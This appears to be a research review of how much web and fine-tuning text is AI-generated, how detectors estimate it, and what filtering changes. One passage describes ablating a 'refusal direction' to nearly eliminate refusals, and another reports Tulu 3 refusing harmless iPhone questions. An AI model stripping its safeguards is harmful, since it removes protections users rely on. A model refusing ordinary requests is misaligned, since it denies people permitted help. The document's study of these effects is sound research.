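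Researchers also have to measure error rates on the same kind of text they are studying. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied the word-frequency method to abstracts of computer science papers from 2020–2022, almost all written by people. It attributed 13.1% of review papers to language models, but only 1.9% of other papers. They corrected each group with its own rate and estimated that language models generated 28.2% of review papers and 18.9% of other papers in 2025. Pangram, which had flagged none of the 2020–2022 papers, gave estimates of 43.3% and 23.3%. Even with false positives corrected, the two methods disagreed, perhaps because they respond differently to AI editing.

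### Five million pages

Visokay and colleagues extended this approach to 5,118,347 pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, made between January 2019 and August 2026. They ranked the web domains in each snapshot by PageRank, which is high for domains with many links from other well-linked domains, and divided the ranking into six tiers. The top tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, so they included all of them. They sampled domains at random from the other tiers, for up to 20,000 domains per snapshot. Within each domain, they then sampled pages at random from those with at least 500 characters of main text.

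They scored every page with the open Pangram model and also scored pages containing English with Binoculars. They sorted the pages into cells by language, length, tier and top-level domain. For example, long English-only .com pages in the lowest tier form one cell. They estimated false-positive rates, which vary between cells, mainly from the 30 snapshots made before 2022. They estimated sensitivity from labelled benchmarks, and it depends only on the detector and on whether the page contains English.

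With two detectors, a page can get flags from both, from either one, or from neither. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the chance of two flags is

$$P(\text{both}) = \pi\,Se_1Se_2 + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)$$

and similar formulas cover the other outcomes. A statistical program looks for the prevalences and error rates that together best explain all the counts. It lets cells with a feature in common inform each other's estimates, fits a smooth trend over time, and allows each detector's error rates to shift once, after 2021, because both the web and the models writing for it have changed. Finally, the researchers weighted each cell by the number of eligible pages it has in the whole snapshot, which undoes the oversampling of well-linked sites.

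Their estimates for August 2026 are:

| Eligible pages | Share with generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All | 23.6% |
| English-only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most linked tier | 11.6% |
| Least linked tier | 27.5% |

Differences in language, length and tier explain little of the variation between top-level domains. If every top-level domain had the same mix of all three, .com would still be at 26.4% and .gov at 7.5%. Growth in the model-generated share has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since.

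### How firm the estimate is

The researchers' 95% interval for the overall share runs from 22.9% to 24.4%. It is narrow because it excludes uncertainty about the model's structure. They also refitted the model in many other ways. Every version that allowed both a trend and a shift in the detectors' error rates gave an estimate between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version without the shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse.

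In a small pilot, the researchers let specificity drift gradually instead of shifting once, and the estimate for the end of the series fell from 24% to somewhere between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The 24% estimate therefore depends on the assumption that specificity changed only once. That assumption is hard to check, since a rise in flags after 2021 could mean more generated text or more false positives, for instance because people have started to write like chatbots, and nobody has a large set of recent web pages of known origin that would distinguish the two.

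The paper doesn't discuss why the open Pangram model's fitted sensitivity is higher than its benchmark sensitivity. For some kinds of English page, the fitted value of sensitivity plus specificity minus one is 0.97, which requires a sensitivity of at least 97%. The later shift lowers this to a little over 90%. On benchmarks outside its training data, the detector's sensitivity is only 72.5%. If that lower rate held on web pages, the same flags would imply an English-only share of about 42%, not 32.8%. If the fitted rate is right, a filter using this detector would catch more of the generated text in an English crawl than benchmarks suggest.

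As expected, the model is also unreliable when prevalence is low. It puts overall prevalence at about 1.9% in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release, although Pangram 4 flagged almost no pages from that period. The model seems to count some false positives as generated text. An error of that size makes the early estimates nearly meaningless but has little effect on those for 2026.

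The second detector, Binoculars, helps less than the design suggests. The model estimates its sensitivity on old web pages at 4.6%, far below its benchmark results, and Visokay and colleagues call it close to uninformative. Binoculars also did not score pages without English, so the non-English figure is the least certain of the main estimates. It ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% across the model versions with a trend and a shift.

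### Why Pew found 10%

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports that 10% of English-language pages in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship, much lower than the 32.8% figure. Pew also sampled Common Crawl and used the same open Pangram model, so the gap needs explaining. One month of growth accounts for less than one percentage point of the gap.

Part of the gap comes from differences in which pages were counted. Pew reports no minimum length, whereas only 58% of all Common Crawl captures met the 500-character minimum. If English captures are typical and none of the ineligible ones contained generated text, 32.8% of eligible pages would be about 19% of all captures. Pew's sample may also include pages in both English and another language. Adding those to the English-only pages lowers the estimate to about 28% of eligible pages, or about 16%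 of all captures under the same assumptions.

Pew Research Center reported the raw share of flagged pages without correcting for errors, but the correction is fairly small. With Pew's false-positive rate of about 1% and the benchmark sensitivity of 72.5%, the formula raises the estimate from 10% to 12.6%. With a sensitivity above 90%, the estimate stays close to 10% because the missed pages and false positives nearly cancel.

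That leaves roughly 16% against 10–13%, and the most likely remaining causes are differences in the text each team scored and the cut-off it used. Pew scored Common Crawl's ready-made text, which includes menus and boilerplate, so a generated article among human-written menus could fall below its threshold. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text first. Pew counted pages that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Visokay and colleagues chose the cut-off that flagged 1% of human benchmark texts. Their setup flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages, over four times Pew's rate, so it probably catches more generated and edited pages too.

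Sampling explains less of the difference between the two estimates. Pew drew pages at random and Visokay and colleagues reweighted theirs, so both samples should represent the crawl as a whole. Sampling matters more for small groups of pages. Pew's 2026 samples contained only 669 .gov pages, so the reported rate of 0.76% corresponds to about five pages.

Pew's 10% lies below the range of roughly 13–19% of all English captures that Visokay and colleagues say their detector would flag, although they say the range "brackets" Pew's figure. They don't show how they calculated the range. Neither team scored the same pages both ways, so it is unclear how much each difference between the studies contributes to the gap. The estimate for eligible pages is more relevant to a developer who discards very short pages anyway.

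### New pages and new sites

A crawl contains many old pages, so the share of generated text among new pages is higher. In the July 2026 crawl, Pew flagged 10% of English pages overall and 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. But most pages have no date, and Pew warns that dated pages are not a random subset. If they were typical, and the detector flagged 1% of older pages, only about a quarter of the English pages in the crawl could have appeared since November 2022. That seems low, so dated pages probably include an unusual number of articles and blog posts, which people often write with chatbots.

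Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at 35%, for new websites in the first half of 2025. They took monthly samples of addresses that the Internet Archive had saved for the first time, with at most one address per site. They took the longest paragraph from each English page, dropped paragraphs under 100 words, and ran the rest through the detector Pangram 3 without correcting for its errors.

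The two results match partly by coincidence, though Pew treats them as broadly consistent. Pew's figure covers dated pages from almost four years, while the other covers sites that were new in a few months of 2025. Requiring a long paragraph probably also raises the share. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words contained generated or edited text, compared with 15.2% of pages with fewer than 150. However, detectors miss more of this text on short pages, and the estimates don't adjust detector sensitivity for length.

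Dolezal and colleagues also found that sites with generated or AI-assisted text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, which supports the worry that generated text narrows a corpus. Months with more such text did not have significantly more factual errors, but this is weak evidence because 50 people checked claims from only five articles each, or fewer than eight articles for each of the 33 months.

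He, Ardi and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, estimated how many websites are mostly generated. They scored 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and trained a simple classifier on the spread of the scores, because errors on single pages tend to cancel out when one source wrote the whole site. In tests, the classifier wrongly labelled 0.12% of human sites as mostly generated and missed about 2% of the generated ones.

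By this measure, 2.0% of sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 were mostly model-generated. The share rose to 25.0% for sites from the first half of 2025, then dropped to 20.9% for those from January to July 2026. The drop may have occurred because the method failed to detect text from the newest models. It missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so He and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

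Counts of generated sites and generated pages can differ widely. One advertising account was linked to 18 generated sites with more than 290,000 posts in total. A site's older pages are an imperfect guide to its newer ones. Among 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% had clearly more machine-like scores afterwards, compared with about 1% when the researchers shuffled the dates at random.

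### What reaches a training corpus

These figures don't measure the share of generated text in a finished training corpus, because developers discard most of what they crawl. Ettinger and colleagues did so for Olmo 3, and *K2-V2* (2025) describes a high-quality selection of web text that retained about 22% of documents.

Such filters change the share of generated pages if they keep them more or less often than human ones. If 24% of pages are generated and a filter keeps them at twice the rate of human pages, their share rises to 39%. If it keeps them at half the rate, the share falls to 14%. Length rules probably raise the share, since long pages are more often generated, and quality classifiers that favor a chatbot's style may raise it too. Pooling old crawls lowers it. Most of the 104 crawls behind Olmo 3 predate ChatGPT, so the share in that corpus should be far below the share in the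 latest snapshot.

There is little direct evidence on how much model-generated text survives the filtering of training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) followed pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of nonsense text. A reconstruction of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of these pages, and a search of more than 443 million documents in the released corpus found only one of them. The nonsense came from a crude program that chains words together, so a chatbot's fluent prose should pass far more easily. The site counts by He and colleagues are more relevant, because the team removed duplicates and applied quality rules written for a training corpus before running the detector. Many mostly generated sites survived, but the study doesn't report their share before filtering, so we can't tell whether the rules raised or lowered it.

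A developer could estimate the model-generated share of a particular corpus by scoring a sample of it. With the invented detector from the worked example, an estimate of 30% from 10,000 random documents would be accurate to within about 1.2 points either way, if the error rates were exact. At the price that Jabarian and Imas found for Pangram in 2025, scoring the sample would cost about $230, compared with millions for a whole crawl. The developer would have to measure the false-positive rate on documents that were captured before 2022 and passed the same filters. The developer should also sample in proportion to how many tokens each document contributes to training, including repeats, because a page repeated seven times in training counts for more than a page used once.

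## Whether removal changes what a model can do

Few researchers have trained models with and without suspected model-generated text to see which is better. The oldest examples come from machine translation, where machine-generated text began appearing in training data more than ten years before ChatGPT.

### Filtering out machine translations

Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. In *MT Detection in Web-Scraped Parallel Corpora*, Rarrick, Quirk and Lewis (2011) estimated that translation software had produced about half of all web content in Latvian and Lithuanian. They trained a classifier to rank bilingual web pages by how likely they were to be good human translations. Then they added the top-ranked sentence pairs to a trusted set of human translations and trained a translation system on the combined set.

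Filtering also makes a dataset smaller, so for comparison Rarrick and colleagues trained other systems on the same number of sentence pairs as in the filtered data, chosen at random. The table shows BLEU scores for English and Latvian on two tests, one balanced across subjects and one of news.

| Web sentence pairs added | Balanced test, top-ranked | Balanced test, random | News test, top-ranked | News test, random |
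|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 27.3 | 24.3 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| 1 million | 30.1 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| 1.5 million | 29.7 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 15.1 |
| 2 million | 29.9 | 28.4 | 15.1 | 15.5 |
| All 2.7 million | 29.7 | 29.7 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

On the balanced test, the best million pairs slightly outperformed all 2.7 million and easily outperformed a random million. On news, random selection outperformed filtering at every size. Random selection also did better on the German and Japanese news tests. For Romanian, filtering outperformed random selection by 1.8 points on the balanced test at one million pairs, but no filtered set matched the full data.

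Rarrick and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor news results. The classifier had partly learned to recognise subjects. The word "argument", for example, usually appears on technical pages, which companies often pay people to translate, so the filter favoured technical text over news. The classifier also gave similar scores to similar documents, so the top-ranked set repeated the same vocabulary and lost rarer words. When they restored low-ranked sentences that contained rare words, the Romanian system scored 0.54 points higher on news than the system trained on the full dataset, but the other systems did not improve.

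These results can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of quality. Annotators labelled the training examples by fluency and accuracy, so the classifier learned to reject bad human translations too. Machine translations in 2011 were also often visibly poor, unlike most chatbot text today. Rarrick and colleagues cite one other test from that year, on English and Russian, in which filtering gave only a small improvement over a random baseline.

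OpenAI took a similar precaution in 2022 with the training data for Whisper, its speech recognition model. The developers removed transcripts that looked like the output of older speech recognition software, such as those written entirely in capitals or without any commas. They did not report training a version without this step, so the effect of the filtering is unknown.

### Down-weighting generated Wikipedia text

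Drayson and colleagues compared ways of sampling text in a chain of language models and also tested whether a detector could stop the decline. The published study covers four models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. An earlier version gives detailed figures for two small ones, GPT-2 and a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model.

They cut Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2 into chunks of 512 tokens and fine-tuned a model on them. The model then wrote a new second half for each chunk. They mixed these half-generated chunks with human ones, fine-tuned the next model on the mixture, and continued for nine generations. Every generation started from the same pretrained model, so errors passed from one generation to the next only through the fine-tuning data.

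The detector was a version of ModernBERT, a small language model for classifying text, trained on human writing and the output of 27 models. Its area under the ROC curve was 98.6% on familiar kinds of text and 94.3% on new subjects and a new generator, GPT-4. It gave each chunk *i* a probability *q* of being generated, which set the chunk's chance of selection:

$$w_i = \frac{(1-q_i)^b}{\sum_j (1-q_j)^b}, \qquad b = 1+\frac{t}{1-t}$$

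Here *t* is the detector's best cut-off, 0.867, which makes *b* about 7.5. Drayson and colleagues introduced the exponent because 71% of the detector's training examples were generated, which biased it towards classifying text as generated. But the exponent also makes selection much stricter. A chunk with *q* = 0.1 is 84 times as likely to enter the training set as one with *q* = 0.5, compared with 1.8 times without the exponent. A chunk with *q* = 0.6 still counts as human under the detector's cut-off, but it is only about 1/450 as likely to be selected as the chunk with *q* = 0.1. In practice the method comes close to deleting everything that the detector doesn't confidently class as human.

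The program then drew chunks at random according to these weights. It could draw the same chunk up to ten times, and it made 1.5 times as many draws as there were chunks in the mixture.

The next table shows perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text when the mixture contained equal parts human chunks, chunks from the previous model and chunks from earlier models.

| Model and sampling method | First model | Ninth generation, unweighted | Ninth generation, weighted |
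|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 50 likeliest tokens | 29.22 | 31.33 | 29.47 |
| GPT-2, unrestricted | 29.26 | 31.82 | 29.74 |
| SmolLM2, 50 likeliest tokens | 13.36 | 14.00 | 13.51 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 13.36 | 13.95 | 13.62 |

Without weighting, perplexity rose modestly, by less than 9% over nine generations, and weighting prevented between 56% and 88% of that rise.

Drayson and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, sampling method and mixture. In 11 of them, weighting left the final perplexity 1.5% to 7.4% lower than without it. In the twelfth, GPT-2 with unrestricted sampling and a mixture that was half human text, perplexity was 25.7% lower. That figure looks like an anomaly, because for the other models and sampling methods the benefit was smaller when the mixture was half human text than when it was a third.

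Most other measures improved too. With weighting, the wording of SmolLM2's output was 6% to 20% more varied. But in two of the SmolLM2 tests, the output scored 10% to 13% lower on MAUVE, a measure of overall resemblance to human text.

### How it could beat a perfect filter

When half the mixture was human-written, the weighted models also did better than models trained after a perfect filter had removed every generated chunk. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen generated text is useful. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that the weighted models trained for longer.

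Suppose the mixture has 100 human and 100 generated chunks. The perfect filter leaves 100 chunks, and the model trains on each once. The weighted method makes 300 draws. If nearly all of these are human chunks, the model trains on each human chunk about three times on average. A small model often keeps improving on its second and third pass through a small dataset, so the weighted method could beat the perfect filter even if the model learned nothing from generated text. The detector also gave some human chunks more weight than others, and those may have been better examples.

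Extra training may also explain part of the advantage over the unweighted models, which saw two thirds as many chunks. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because in the tests shown in the table, the unweighted models ended up worse than the first model despite training on 1.5 times as many chunks.

Two more runs would settle this question. One would train the model for three passes over the perfectly filtered data. The other would keep the detector's weights but match the number of draws in the unweighted run. The earlier version of the study reports neither run, and its only multiplier is 1.5.

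### How far the result applies

Filtering was unusually safe in this experiment. In the half-human mixture, every generated chunk had a human counterpart with the same opening and the original ending, so deleting the generated chunk never removed a subject from the data. On the web, a generated page may be the only one about a local bus route or a discontinued printer, and filtering it out would remove that information along with the generated style.

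The test also favoured human text because it measured how well the models predicted human-written Wikipedia articles, and the human training chunks came from Wikipedia too. In a web crawl, human text isn't necessarily better training data than model-generated text, because many human pages are worse than the average chatbot answer.

Each chain of models also learned only from its own earlier output, whereas a web crawl mixes the output of many models with AI-edited text, which detectors handle less well. Because the experiment used fine-tuning, every generation started with what the models had learned in pretraining. Drayson and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more from filtering, citing the theory of *Strong Model Collapse*, but their largest model had 1.7 billion parameters.

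### Choosing among generated texts

A detector can also rank texts already known to be generated. In *Regurgitative Training*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to translate German into English, using 5,000 translations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. They added the translations in batches of 1,000, starting with those a detector rated most human-like.

This ordering helped with translations by Llama 2 and, to a smaller extent, GPT-3.5. It didn't help with GPT-4's, which were the hardest for the detector to recognise. None of the fine-tuned models performed as well as one trained on human translations. The detector therefore helped most with the weakest translator, Llama 2, where a quality filter might have removed much of the same text.

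Zhang and colleagues also tried ranking by predicted translation quality, and this gave small gains in fine-tuning too. The two approaches differed more in small translation models that they trained from scratch. When a fairly good model learned from its own translations, ranking them by the model's confidence gave no consistent benefit. With the detector's ranking, the model kept pace with one trained on human translations for more than 20 batches. This is some evidence for judging text by its resemblance to human writing, though a model's confidence is only a rough measure of quality. The models are also old, and the text consisted of single translated sentences.

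A newer experiment suggests that the signals behind many detectors are a poor guide to which generated texts to keep. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on its own output for six generations. In each generation, the model wrote 80 documents and Mitchell kept 40 for training. One run kept a random 40. Another kept the documents in which the model's next-word predictions were least certain, a measure closely related to perplexity. A third kept the least repetitive documents, as measured by a program that checked how soon each passage departed from anything earlier in the same document.

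Compared with random selection, the repetition filter left the last generation with 42% more distinct three-word sequences and a 30% larger vocabulary. Selection by uncertainty did not significantly improve either. Mitchell selected varied documents and then measured variety, which partly guaranteed the result, and did not test what the models could do. Still, the filter could be applied to any corpus containing generated text with little computation, because it needs neither a language model nor a decision about whether a person or a model wrote each document.

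### The cost of removing too much

Myakala and colleagues tried to show that pruning suspect text restores a model's knowledge. They put eight statements about invented people and things into a small pool of clean text, then added contaminated text until it made up 70% of the total. Their program scored the 37 resulting pieces and removed the most suspicious. They then fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on the rest and counted how many of the eight statements it could recall.

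Before any pruning, the model recalled all eight facts with one kind of contamination and seven with the other, so there was almost nothing to restore. Recall stayed high until the program had removed 60% of the pieces. At 75%, it fell to six and five facts, because the program had almost run out of contaminated text and started deleting the documents that contained the facts.

Myakala and colleagues attribute the lack of an initial effect to the design of this toy test. Training ran for a fixed 40 steps on a tiny dataset, so the model saw each fact often enough to memorise it despite the contamination. The drop at the end illustrates why developers who decide in advance what share of a corpus to remove need a good estimate of how much of it is model-generated. If they remove more than that share, some of what they remove must be human text.

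### The missing pretraining comparison

No published study seems to have compared a model trained on a web corpus with suspected model-generated text removed to one trained on the same number of tokens from the unfiltered corpus. The comparison of models trained on different Common Crawl snapshots came close, but the snapshots also differed in other ways. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering in general matters less as training compute increases, but its web pages date from before 2023 and probably include little generated text.

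*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is a good example of such an experiment, although its filters removed documents by subject instead of authorship. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. Filtering left less text, so the models trained on filtered data saw some of it more than once. The researchers also replaced some of the removed documents with similar ones that a classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. Without a step like this, a filter changes the mix of subjects as well as what it was meant to change.

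A test of whether authorship matters should also control for the amount of text removed. The open Pangram detector would flag about 27% of recent English-only pages. If flagged pages are of average length, removing them would leave roughly 73 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token corpus, and a model trained on 100 billion tokens would have to repeat some text. The control model should therefore be trained on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random, with the same amount of repetition. Researchers sometimes omit this control. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), which used a language model to remove low-quality lines from web pages, lists random data reduction among the comparisons still to be made.

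The researchers should also match the randomly removed pages to those the detector removes by type of site, length, subject and date. Visokay and colleagues traced most of the growth in generated and AI-edited text to poorly connected sites, so a detector would remove more pages from those sites than from well-connected ones. If the control model lost pages evenly from all sites, any difference between the two models might come from the mix of sites. The 2011 news results show how much this can matter.

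Six training sets would cover the main questions:

| Training data | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Recent pages, unfiltered | Starting point for the recent pages |
| Recent pages without those the detector flags | Overall effect of the filter |
| Recent pages after matched random removal | Effect of having less text and a different mix of sites |
| Recent pages after equal removal by quality score | Whether authorship matters beyond quality |
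| Pages from before 2022, unfiltered | Starting point for the old pages |
| Pages from before 2022 without those the detector flags | Cost of the detector's mistakes |

If filtering the old pages improved a model trained on them, the improvement couldn't come from removing generated text. The detector might instead be removing repetitive site templates.

A null result would be hard to interpret if the detector missed too much model-generated text. To test whether a cleaner corpus gives a larger effect, the researchers could filter one copy of the corpus with the open Pangram model and another with Pangram 4, which misses less. They could also add known model-generated pages to an otherwise human corpus, which would allow a comparison with a perfect filter.

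A filtering experiment should measure benchmark scores and how well the model predicts ordinary text. It should also include questions about facts that appear on only a few pages, since careless filtering could remove those pages. For new human writing, researchers could use texts whose authors recorded their keystrokes as they wrote.

The experiment would be fairly cheap at a small scale. Training a model of 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 500 hours on one H100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed. Three runs on each of the six training sets would take about 9,000 GPU-hours, or $18,000 at $2 an hour. Repeats are needed because the effect may be no larger than the variation between runs. Scoring the pages with the open Pangram model would add perhaps 2,000 GPU-hours.

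Testing one small model size would not be enough, because *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that the benefit of filtering depends on the amount of computation. By the same arithmetic, training a single model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance* on the same number of tokens would take about 16,000 GPU-hours, so researchers might run only the most informative comparisons at that scale. The experiment would still measure the effect of only one round of training. To find out whether small losses build up, researchers would have to let each finished model write new pages, add them to its own corpus and train again.

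## Chatbot answers in training data, and what removing them changes

Some effects of training on chatbot text are easier to check than a change in general ability. For example, a model may identify itself as another company's assistant, refuse requests in stock phrases, or write in a recognisable chatbot style. Fine-tuning also takes little enough compute that developers can repeat it with part of the data removed, so a few controlled comparisons exist.

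### Models that give another model's name

*Who do LLMs self identify as*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports how 190 models answered short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. The models had no system prompt, the hidden instructions that often tell a chatbot its name. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only 8% of all answers contained one. Each model answered 320 times, so even a model that rarely gives a wrong name is likely to do so at least once. If it does so once in 200 answers, the chance is 80%.

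A consistent wrong name is more informative than an occasional one. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was almost always Claude, and some Olmo models named ChatGPT just as consistently. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but claimed more than a dozen different identities, which suggests it had never learned a stable name. The language of the question also matters. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only when asked in Chinese, perhaps because much of the chatbot text in Chinese comes from other models.

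When a model gives the wrong name for itself, that doesn't show how chatbot text got into its training data. After iFlytek's Spark appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, the company blamed public datasets that many developers share. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found such confusion in 7 of 27 models. The confused models' outputs differed markedly from those of the models they named, and the paper attributed the confusion to hallucination, not copying. The comparison is good evidence that the confused models weren't ChatGPT under another name, but it can't rule out copied training data, because a model fine-tuned on a few thousand ChatGPT answers would also write differently from ChatGPT.

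The evidence on Kimi K3 is similarly ambiguous. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* cites a test by Ryan Greenblatt in which K3 completed a partly written answer with dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude models never identify themselves by these names. Programmers use them in software that calls Claude, so K3 could have learned them from logged exchanges or public code.

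### What models learn before fine-tuning

DeepSeek has been unusually open about chatbot text in its web data. In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it trained its base model, V3-Base, on plain web pages and e-books without adding synthetic data. It also says some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers" that the model may have learned from. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that DeepSeek acknowledges something similar in its *Nature* paper, where it says any such outputs were included unintentionally.

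DeepSeek denies that its reasoning model R1 learned by copying examples from other models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company has an interest in blaming the web, but its explanation is plausible. In the tests for *Some models don't identify with their official name*, DeepSeek V3 named another model in 16% of its responses and V3.2 Speciale in 77%. But both models had been fine-tuned, so their answers don't show what they learned from web pages alone.

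*Base LLMs refuse too* tested three base models on 100 harmful requests, counting an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

Two of the three, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, were trained on data collected after ChatGPT's release, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. But LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and often amounted to saying that it didn't understand or didn't know how. Chatbot text therefore can't be the only cause. People also turn down requests, and a prompt formatted as a conversation with an assistant makes a refusal a likely continuation. A commenter on the post found that Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests, and refused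 all of them after the commenter added two sentences describing a helpful and polite AI assistant.

The researchers also compared the models' internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, and used the average difference as a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the activations almost eliminated refusals in the Gemma and Qwen base models, even when the direction came from the chat versions, but it didn't work in the LLaMA base model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen a mechanism that the Gemma and Qwen base models had already learned.

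This difference might come from ChatGPT text on the web, but the models also differ in ability and data preparation. Gemma's developers filtered out unsafe text, and Qwen's developers added instruction data when pretraining the next version, Qwen2. On this evidence, removing chatbot text from a pretraining corpus would more likely change the wording of refusals than prevent them.

### Answers from paid workers

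Fine-tuning answers are often too short for a general detector, but whoever collects them knows the prompts and can use them to improve detection. For example, a detector given the prompt would have rated the capybara passage as much more predictable. A developer can also collect a chatbot's answers to the same prompts and train a classifier on them, as Veselovsky and colleagues did in their Mechanical Turk study.

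*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) describes a larger test in July 2023, with 168 workers on the research platform Prolific. About 53% of the workers had copied text, compared with 89% in the Mechanical Turk study. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and 9% of the others. The classifier didn't use the copying records, so the difference is independent evidence that it was detecting model-generated text.

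These figures imply that the classifier flagged about a third of the Prolific summaries. If every flag among workers who hadn't copied was a false positive, and the classifier missed no generated summaries, the corrected share would be about 27%. Like the Mechanical Turk estimate, this figure is too old to show current rates. Keystroke records may also be weaker evidence today, because software agents can type an answer into a form one character at a time.

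Preference data is harder to check, because a worker who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better submits only a click, so there is no wording to analyse. The developer has to rely on other evidence, such as how long the worker took or whether they copied the answers out of the form.

### Naming the source model

A classifier can try to identify which model wrote a text that is known or strongly suspected to be generated. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) gave several models the same prompts and fine-tuned a text-embedding model, which represents a text as a list of numbers, to recognise which model wrote each answer. The classifier chose correctly among ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It could often recognise chat models from the first few tokens of an answer. The differences between models persisted after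 another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text.

Several small habits of style can together indicate which model wrote an answer. In one set of tests in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the word "genuinely" in 92% of its answers and an em dash in none, while GPT-5.2 used "genuinely" in 37% and an em dash in 92%. If the two habits are independent, 92% of Claude's answers and about 3% of GPT-5.2's would contain "genuinely" but no em dash. An answer with that combination is about 31 times as likely to come from Claude, if those are the only two candidates and were equally likely to begin with. A trained classifier combines many more such differences.

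A classifier with five labels will assign one of them even to a text written by a person or a sixth model. The labels may work better for families of models than for single versions. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports that writing habits are often consistent within a family. Its classifier recognised one model's text on an unfamiliar subject more easily than another model's text on a familiar one. A model that was trained on Claude's answers might also have some of Claude's habits, so a label can identify a style without proving which model produced the text.

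### Phrase and identity filters

The simplest filters search for sentences that identify their writer as a chatbot. Volunteers wrote the conversations in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), and the organisers told them not to paste answers from other models. The organisers also removed messages with phrases such as "as a large language model", but acknowledged that some ChatGPT text would remain.

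*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models. Its developers removed messages containing keywords such as "OpenAI", as well as answers that gave information about models or their developers. They also hand-wrote answers to 24 fixed prompts and included each one ten times. Those 240 examples made up 0.03% of the 939,344 in the mix.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed mentions of date cut-offs and text indicating that an example was written by or for a particular model. They note that when much of the data is distilled from other models, getting a model to identify itself correctly takes considerable work on the data and the system prompt. Their general and content filters together removed less than 4% of any dataset in their published breakdown. They also removed answers in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese, to keep the model's responses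 in English. That filter can also remove a clue to the text's origin, because much of their reasoning data came from Chinese models.

Neither team seems to have published a comparison of how often its model gave a wrong name with and without these filters. Some Olmo models consistently answer that they are ChatGPT, so the problem has persisted in that family, but it is unclear how much worse it would have been without filtering.

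A phrase filter can also miss examples that teach an odd refusal. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Tulu 3 refused a wide range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. The researchers searched the fine-tuning data for the phone's name and found several refusals to give technical details about it. The model seems to have learned to refuse questions that mention the phone rather than questions that ask for confidential information. Retraining without those examples would give stronger evidence of the cause than a keyword match does.

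### What happened after retraining

The Tulu 3 developers retrained their 8-billion-parameter model without some larger parts of the data, including WildChat, the safety data and the "persona" data. The WildChat data consists of real users' conversations with GPT-4. The safety data pairs harmful or unanswerable requests, and harmless requests that resemble them, with suitable answers. The persona data covers mathematics, coding and precise instructions, and models wrote both its prompts and its answers.

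| Fine-tuning data | Examples removed | Average score | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | None | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 11% | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 12% | 58.0 | 12.4 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Without persona data | 30% | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 93.9 |

Every removal lowered the average by more than the 0.3 points that separated five runs with different random seeds. The losses were mostly in the skills that each dataset taught. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as how many paragraphs to write, and some of the persona data contained the same kinds of instruction. The large drop on IFEval therefore partly reflects the loss of training on those instructions.

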